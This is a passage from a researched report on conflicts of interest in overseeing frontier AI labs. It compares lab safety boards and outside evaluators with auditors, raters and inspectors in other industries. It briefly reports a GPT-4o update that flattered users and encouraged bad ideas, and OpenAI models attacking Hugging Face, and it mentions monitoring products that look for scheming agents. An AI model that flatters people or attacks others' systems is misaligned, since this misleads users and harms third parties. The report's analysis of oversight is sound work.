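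Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) then tested that theory in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, an experiment with 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap was modest, and the difference between the groups' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the auditors had reason to be on their guard, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

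In a follow-up, 112 volunteers played the buyer and seller of an invented company and the agents who advised them. Each agent also gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw, with a bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's estimate.

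Moore and colleagues found no clear difference between agents on a flat fee and agents who earned more when their side did well, but each group had only about nine agents, so they could easily have missed one. If taking a side is enough to bias people, a lab could not remove the bias just by paying its safety staff in cash instead of shares. The result also gives no reason to trust critics just because they are outsiders. The buyers' agents were biased too, in the opposite direction, and a campaigner who sets out to stop a launch is in much the same position.

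### Warnings, lists and confessions

Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it. Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference. Babcock and colleagues had earlier warned bargainers about the bias, and the bargainers expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

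Making students write down the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained did work in the 1997 experiment. Among the half of the pairs who had to do this, the gap between their guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. This is the best evidence against the case for outsiders, because a lab could likewise make the team behind a model write out the strongest reasons for thinking it unsafe. Labs would be foolish not to try. But the students saved legal fees by being realistic, whereas a lab that decides against a launch loses revenue. And the experimenters, who did not care which side won, made the students do the exercise. Inside a lab, the managers who want to launch could skip it or let it become a formality.

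Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied people who guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, the guessers and advisers were all students, and the guessers earned more for accurate guesses.

| What advisers earned more for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice |
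|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Cain suggests that advisers who expect people to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate, and that they may also feel misleading someone is fair once that person has been warned. After disclosure, the guessers discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

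People tended to guess too low in the coin-jar experiment, so inflated advice sometimes helped them by accident. Cain therefore ran a second experiment with house prices, which people estimated better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden interest in high guesses suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose the interest suggested about $255,000.

Disclosure works better when people can turn the conflict down. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped others estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When the advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosing it raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. When they could choose how they were paid, 63% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret but only 33% if they had to disclose it, and the advice was much more accurate with disclosure. Cain and Banker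 remain sceptical in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). They accept that experiments disagree, but argue that those with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

A frontier lab cannot avoid its main conflict of interest, because it sells the models it judges. If it only discloses that conflict, as Olah did in Rome, it is in the same position as the advisers with the coin jars. Its staff may feel freer to give themselves the benefit of the doubt, though no one has tested this at a lab. A lab could avoid smaller conflicts, for example by not paying its safety testers in shares or by keeping the executive responsible for a launch out of the safety decision. It might be more willing to do so if it had to publish these arrangements. Publishing the test results helps more than disclosing a motive, because other experts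 can then look for mistakes.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's original design was a serious attempt to separate control from profit. A nonprofit board governed the company, its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. The board could dismiss the chief executive, so in principle it could stop anything the company was doing.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

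The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the OpenAI board's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman and concluded that it had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The staff who opposed the dismissal may also have thought the board was wrong, since it had barely explained itself. The episode is therefore not clear evidence that money defeated safety, but it does show that directors with no shares could not enforce their decision against employees and an investor who had a great deal to lose. The directors had also been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Nobody has reported that this board ever blocked a model's release.

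OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The committee reviews major releases and can delay one until OpenAI deals with any concerns it raises.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after an outside campaign and long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation also chooses the members of its safety committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' returns.

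On paper, these powers are stronger than most companies give anyone. But at the time of the restructuring, Altman and every other member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has intervened several times or approved every release.

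### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. Trustees hold no shares in the company, so they are less tied to its interests than employees are.

Anthropic's trust can put people on the board, but it does not approve models. If the company were about to release something dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and the launch could easily happen first. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

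There is no public record of the trust stopping a release or removing a director. It was in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models it could not make safe. The trustees did not object in public. They may have objected privately, or they may have agreed with Kaplan that a one-sided promise was pointless.

### Safety teams

Executives appoint the labs' safety teams, set their budgets and can shut the teams down. The teams usually only advise. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, subject to oversight by the board committee.

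In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A smaller case shows more clearly how a lab can discount a warning from its own testers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged them in bad ideas. According to OpenAI's own account, some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. After users complained, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that launching it had been the wrong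 decision. This could have happened without any dishonesty, because the people deciding had only vague doubts to weigh against encouraging test results.

Moore and colleagues describe a worse case at Arthur Andersen. The firm had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the rules, but top leaders overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account.

Caution inside a lab sometimes delays or limits a release. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, and the company released it in August. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is a stronger example because the company gave up general sales of a finished model. In both cases the company's leaders agreed with the decision. Cases where a safety team stopped a launch that the leaders wanted are much harder to find.

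### Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower channel lets employees bypass their own managers and warn someone who might act. The channel itself cannot block anything, and the company usually runs it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

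California has since filled part of that gap. The law that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and to tell them what happens to their reports. It protects those employees if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. But it covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may not qualify. No lab has publicly credited such a channel with stopping a release. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reasons for it, may also have made some of their colleagues more careful about speaking up.

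### The case for insiders

Defenders of internal checks can fairly argue that outsiders would do worse. Employees know how a model was trained, which tests it has already seen and where its builders took shortcuts. They can notice a problem halfway through training, months before an outside evaluator gets access, and fix it the same day. Many of them joined because they were worried about AI. Their judgement may be slightly biased, but an impartial outsider with only three weeks of access could miss the problem entirely.

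Even Moore and colleagues, who distrust auditors, argue that the threat of a lawsuit is too slow and uncertain to counter daily pressure from clients, and that effective accountability has to come quickly and from inside the firm. They propose giving internal watchdogs legal protection, so that executives cannot simply overrule them as Andersen's executives did.

But good insiders make outside checks more useful. A tester who thinks a model seems slightly off is in a stronger position if an evaluator may ask next week what the testers said. An evaluator with three weeks to test the model will find more if employees can say where to look. Insiders' knowledge also doesn't solve the problem of trust. If Larkspur's safety team is unbiased and concludes that the new model is safe, the hospitals will hear the same announcement they would have heard from a team that had talked itself into that conclusion.

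Some work has to stay with the lab's employees. They must watch training runs as they happen, and monitor the models the lab uses internally before outsiders know about them. Only employees can repair a model or search months of confidential records, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack. In an emergency, such as a model attacking a hospital's network, an outside evaluator can raise the alarm, but someone at the lab has to shut the model down.

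## How well have outside auditors worked in other industries?

Accountants, credit raters and pollution auditors have judged companies from outside for decades, usually for a fee from the company they judge. Moore and colleagues' experiments with invented companies suggest that these fees slightly bias their judgments. Evidence from real markets shows how large the bias becomes when their livelihoods depend on the fees. In one Indian state, researchers changed this arrangement and measured the results.

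### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state with some of the country's most polluted rivers and industrial districts (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 the Gujarat High Court had required the more polluting kinds of plant to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose its auditor, agreed a price and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

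Nobody involved trusted the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000 rupees. At least some auditors were evidently not taking the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

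1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. Auditors got a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

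Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. The legal limit for dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met it, and put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit and only 19% in that band. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

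Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported too many dust readings just under the limit.

Several audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm reported more violations at plants where the new rules applied than at plants that had hired it themselves, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

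About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, that is a difference of about 40 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

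The regulator's enforcement habits explain the pattern, because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a heavy penalty. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit. In more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, it threatened closure or had the plant's electricity cut off.

Nobody knows which of the four changes had the largest effect, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately and the changes depend on one another. If a common pool had paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would have kept choosing lenient ones. Without the repeat readings, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept making up numbers.

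There is some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus because it began a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors report more honestly, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

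On a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Many of Gujarat's auditors must also have known they were making up data, and bonuses and surprise checks may have less effect on an evaluator who sincerely gives a client the benefit of the doubt.

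### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying, the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Those companies want high ratings because they can then borrow at lower interest rates.

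Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging bond issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When investors were paying S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

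The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. This is a small change, and the earlier ratings may not have been more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh. But because the comparison holds the bond constant, it is good evidence that who paid influenced the rating.

Charging investors for ratings again would not make the ratings neutral, because an investor who already owns a bond also prefers a particular rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which people acting as raters leaned towards the position of the investor paying them. They leaned less when the rated company had sophisticated investors, who would presumably notice a skewed rating.

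*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch, a third agency, had gained more market share, and that those ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default. Many regulators had hoped that more competition would discipline the agencies. Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. On one of the paper's estimates, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

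Becker and Milbourn think the reason is that competition gives rating agencies less incentive to protect their reputations. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from one inflated rating, but it has less to lose when a competitor takes some of those future profits. They doubt that issuers were simply shopping for the highest rating, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays.

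Later findings are mixed on whether competition makes credit ratings less strict. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2016) allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. A larger study of 26 countries from 1994 to 2019, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022), found stricter ratings where S&P and Moody's had more of the market. The harm from competition is therefore uncertain, but none of this research suggests that adding raters would by itself make ratings stricter.

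### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for an estimated 70% of clinical trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded trials with others. The industry-funded trials were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. Yet they did no worse on standard checks of their methods, and they were better at keeping doctors and patients from knowing who was getting which drug. But their conclusions matched their own results less often.

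*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs under different funders, to account for the possibility that companies fund trials of better drugs. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of fourteen trials against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. Effexor did better in one of the three trials that others funded.

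Most of that gap came from selective publication. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, much of the sponsors' advantage vanished. The advantage also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance, since registration lets outsiders see when a result is missing. These findings suggest that a company can distort the evidence without influencing any tester, as long as it controls which results are published.

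### Who exposes corporate fraud

People without an official role like that of auditors, raters or trial researchers also expose a lot of wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought it to light. The company's own management or board did so in roughly a third of the cases. The table covers the other 152 cases, leaving out a few minor groups.

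| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Sometimes a reward or protection from blame; often their jobs |
| Short sellers, who bet on a share price falling | 14.5% | Profit if the price fell |
| Stock analysts | about 14% | Reputation |
| Journalists | 13% | A scoop and a better career |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% | Little; they came across it in their normal work |
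| Auditors | 10.5% | Often the client |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator | 7% | Little; it was their duty |
| Shareholders | 3% | The value of their shares |
| Law firms | 3% | Fees from suing |

The two groups with a legal duty to catch fraud, the auditors and the SEC, together exposed fewer than a fifth of these cases. Weighting each case by the size of its fines and settlements raises the journalists' share to 24% and lowers the auditors' to 7%. These figures cover only frauds that became public, so they leave out any frauds that auditors prevented or quietly got a company to stop.

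Access explains some of the pattern, because employees and industry regulators come across evidence at work, while outsiders have to look for it. Personal stakes also explain some of it. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds and 14% of those elsewhere. The rewards in three settled cases were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Health care had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries, which suggests that such large rewards did not lead to more false accusations.

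Auditors had an incentive not to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed one lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. They did not clearly win new clients in return. Journalists did better. None of the 17 who broke such a story had moved to a worse job a year later, while 12% of their colleagues in similar positions had. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

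People may look for a problem and speak up about it because they have a stake in the outcome, but that stake also makes them easy to dismiss. When Fortune magazine was preparing the first sceptical article about the energy company Enron, Enron's chairman complained to the managing editor that the magazine was relying on someone who would profit if the share price fell. The source's motive was no evidence that Enron's accounts were accurate, and they were in fact false. Readers could check the article's claims, which they could not have done if the source had only announced a verdict.

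### Arthur Andersen and the reforms

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $52 million, more than half of that for services other than auditing. After Enron failed in 2001, Andersen's staff turned out to have destroyed documents about the account, and the firm collapsed the next year. Fear for its reputation, which in theory should keep an auditor honest, seems not to have restrained Andersen. Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that its work was known to have declined before Enron, yet it had not lost market share. Andersen had also promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended over the accounts of another client, Waste Management.

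Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law moved the hiring of auditors from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays for its own audit. It also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and set up a board to inspect and fine accounting firms. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress did not require it.

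The auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% before the scandals to 24% afterwards. Dyck and colleagues connect this with a new professional standard, adopted in October 2002, that made auditors more responsible for looking for fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the standard and Andersen's collapse all came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The increase still shows that auditors can catch more fraud when looking for it is part of their job. The Act also protected employees who reported fraud, but the researchers found no sign that this led more of them to come forward.

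### Inspectors inside the gates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its own resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site without notice and may not own shares in the companies they oversee. The commission limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to its staff. Industry fees cover most of the commission's budget, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or stop paying because it dislikes their findings.

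Even so, the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed damage that nearly caused a disaster. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's headquarters had wanted plants like this one to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February. The commission's own inspector general later concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense. Inspectors can therefore overlook a problem even with complete access, and an agency can give too much weight to a company's costs without owning shares in it.

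American aviation regulators went further in trusting the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

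A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the FAA had delegated too much certification work to Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. These employees had expertise that the FAA lacked, but Boeing controlled their careers. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees do the work and banned companies from interfering with them.

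A frontier lab has more freedom than Boeing had, because no American agency has to certify a model before its release. An embedded evaluator, who works temporarily inside a lab but is employed by another organization, is more like a resident inspector at a nuclear plant. Unlike the plant, though, the lab can usually decide whether to invite that person back.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's regulator had a numeric limit for each pollutant, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team with the same equipment could check an auditor's readings. Frontier AI has no equivalent limits. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of tests on the same model to confirm that the first had reported them truthfully, perhaps more cheaply than a college could send a team to a factory. But the main dispute is often whether those tests were enough, and two competent evaluators may disagree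 about that. An accuracy bonus would be risky in such a case, because evaluators paid to match each other could learn to repeat the common opinion.

Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are only a handful of frontier labs, few evaluators who can test their models, and large differences between models. Random assignment achieves little when only two or three groups are qualified. It would also waste what an evaluator had learned about a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's books. A common pool of money is easier to copy, since it works just as well with few evaluators, and some proposals for AI audits include one.

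Unannounced checks could also work for AI labs. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of ordinary audits in advance and could run their filters on those days, while the colleges came unannounced. A lab that picks a model and gives an evaluator three weeks with it knows when the test will happen. Registering tests in advance, as medical researchers now do, would make it harder for a lab to publish only those that went well.

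The largest difference between Gujarat and the AI industry is in what happens after an audit. Gujarat's regulator had a record of closing plants and cutting off their electricity, so the owners of the dirtiest ones had reason to fear an honest reading. No regulator has a comparable record of penalising AI labs for what evaluators found. If Gujarat's regulator had not acted on the audits, the reforms might well have made them more honest without reducing pollution.

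## Does any outside critic have no stake?

The pollution auditors in Gujarat had one large stake, their fee, and the researchers could remove most of the conflict by changing who paid it. Evaluators of frontier AI have more to gain and lose. A lab may pay them, give them free use of its models, invite them back to test the next one, or hire them. Their donors may own shares in the lab, and their friends or spouses may work there. Many evaluators also entered the field for a cause, usually preventing a catastrophe.

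### Who pays the evaluators

METR has the strictest rules on money. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explains in a forum post (Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that turning down the labs' money is difficult because METR has to compete with them to hire people who might otherwise work there.

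METR accepts what it calls a "significant" amount of free use of the labs' models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as one of the company's evaluators. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally, and METR's free use is in some tension with that. METR has to use the models to evaluate them, but it could in principle pay for its other uses.

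METR's ban on gifts covers lab employees but not investors in the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in the same round, and his foundation Schmidt Sciences also supports METR. If they still hold those shares, a METR report that hurt Anthropic would cost two of METR's backers money. The influence is probably weak, since METR has many donors and nobody has reported that either man asked for anything.

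Transluce takes money from people much closer to the labs. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. An organisation that would lose nearly a third of its revenue if one company's staff stopped giving has a reason not to offend them, though Anthropic employees who donate to a watchdog presumably want it to speak up about problems. The figures also count only donors who worked at a lab when they gave, so they would omit a gift from someone who had left with valuable shares.

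Transluce has not done a paid evaluation, though its policy allows them. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests. It discloses in each public report whether it was paid, and it never lets payment depend on the results. This removes the incentive to report a favorable result in order to get paid, but SecureBio still has an incentive to keep customers coming back, as the bond raters did.

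A common pool would weaken that incentive, as it did in Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier labs pay into one fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator who annoyed one lab could keep its funding, but one who annoyed all of them might lose it if the forum, which the labs founded, awarded the grants.

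### Access, jobs and marriages

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab has a stake that is hard to remove, because its work requires the lab's permission to test the next unreleased model. If METR published a harsh report, it might lose access to the lab and could then no longer do the work its donors pay for. METR has admitted that it held back some unflattering claims about labs.

Jobs create a similar problem. Frontier labs want to hire the people who can judge a frontier model, usually for much more than a nonprofit can pay. Many of these people have already worked at a lab. Barnes came from OpenAI and was slow to get rid of its shares because the company allowed sales only occasionally. OpenAI also refused to let staff donate their shares, so in 2021 Barnes made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of their value. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, led OpenAI's work on readiness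 for very capable AI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Ties between outside critics and labs can be personal as well as professional. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR investigated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who soon afterwards joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. That is a fair answer to the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating the company, but it doesn't settle whether METR should use a different investigator next time.

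### Sellers, governments and campaigners

Apollo Research's monitoring product will sell better if customers worry that their AI agents will misbehave, so Apollo has a commercial reason to find scheming. It also needs the labs to keep giving it access, which is a reason to be gentle with them. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more obvious interest. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture passes Anthropic's test because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic. But AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers, rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier labs, a condition Accenture would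 probably not meet.

AVERI's stake is in the practice of auditing. When AVERI launched, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from current and former lab employees below executive rank. Brundage (2026) argues in AVERI's founding paper that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food or company accounts do, and AVERI supported an Illinois law that will require audits. AVERI will matter more if audits spread, but this gain doesn't depend on which labs pass them.

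Government institutes do not need fees, and their staff are paid regardless of what they find, but their ministers may still prefer one finding. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department contains the centre, presented this as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may well have been sound, but the opposite result would have been awkward to announce. The British government signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that covered using their models in public services. A damning report from its own institute would embarrass the ministers who signed.

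The Catholic Church earns no money from a launch or a delay, so it has about as little financial stake as any critic Olah could have addressed. But it has a teaching to defend, and a lab founder's presence at the presentation brought the encyclical attention. Campaign groups usually depend on donors who share their alarm. OpenAI has treated its critics' funding as a weak point. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, looking for links to Elon Musk, who was suing the company. The Midas Project, one of those groups, said Musk was not funding it.

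### The evaluators' own standard

The closest thing to a common rule is AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote themselves and use to call themselves independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published it in December 2025. On its *Governance* page, Transluce describes itself as the forum's founder and chair.

Under AEF-1, the lab that made the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The lab may pay for the work, as SecureBio's practice shows, but the payment must not depend on the results. The evaluator has to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose any conflicts relevant to each evaluation. A checklist includes questions about specific ties, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator.

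METR's own policy has a broader test. Its staff are to write down the full details of any conflict and of the person's role in the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. The test covers ties that nobody could have foreseen and put on a checklist. But METR has to imagine the outsider's answer, and people who have worked in a small field for years may see nothing remarkable in a friendship or an old job that would bother a stranger.

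Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, has put that question to the whole forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 28 November 2026) argues that the public would not trust evaluators with so many links to the industry. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026), examines AEF-1 for loopholes.

The checklist's most obvious gap is that it covers only people who work for a lab "simultaneously", so it misses someone who left last month or has an offer to start next month. Scientific journals routinely ask about past interests. *PNAS*, for example, counts any interest from the previous 48 months.

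Bak-Coleman's first example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, and although the checklist did not cover job talks, METR disclosed them in its own report, which Bak-Coleman cites. It is fair to ask why METR considered disclosure enough when it could have taken the evaluator off the work. It is also hard to say which finding would have helped the evaluator get the job. News that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year before might alarm a regulator, but it came out two weeks before the IPO and would have pleased investors.

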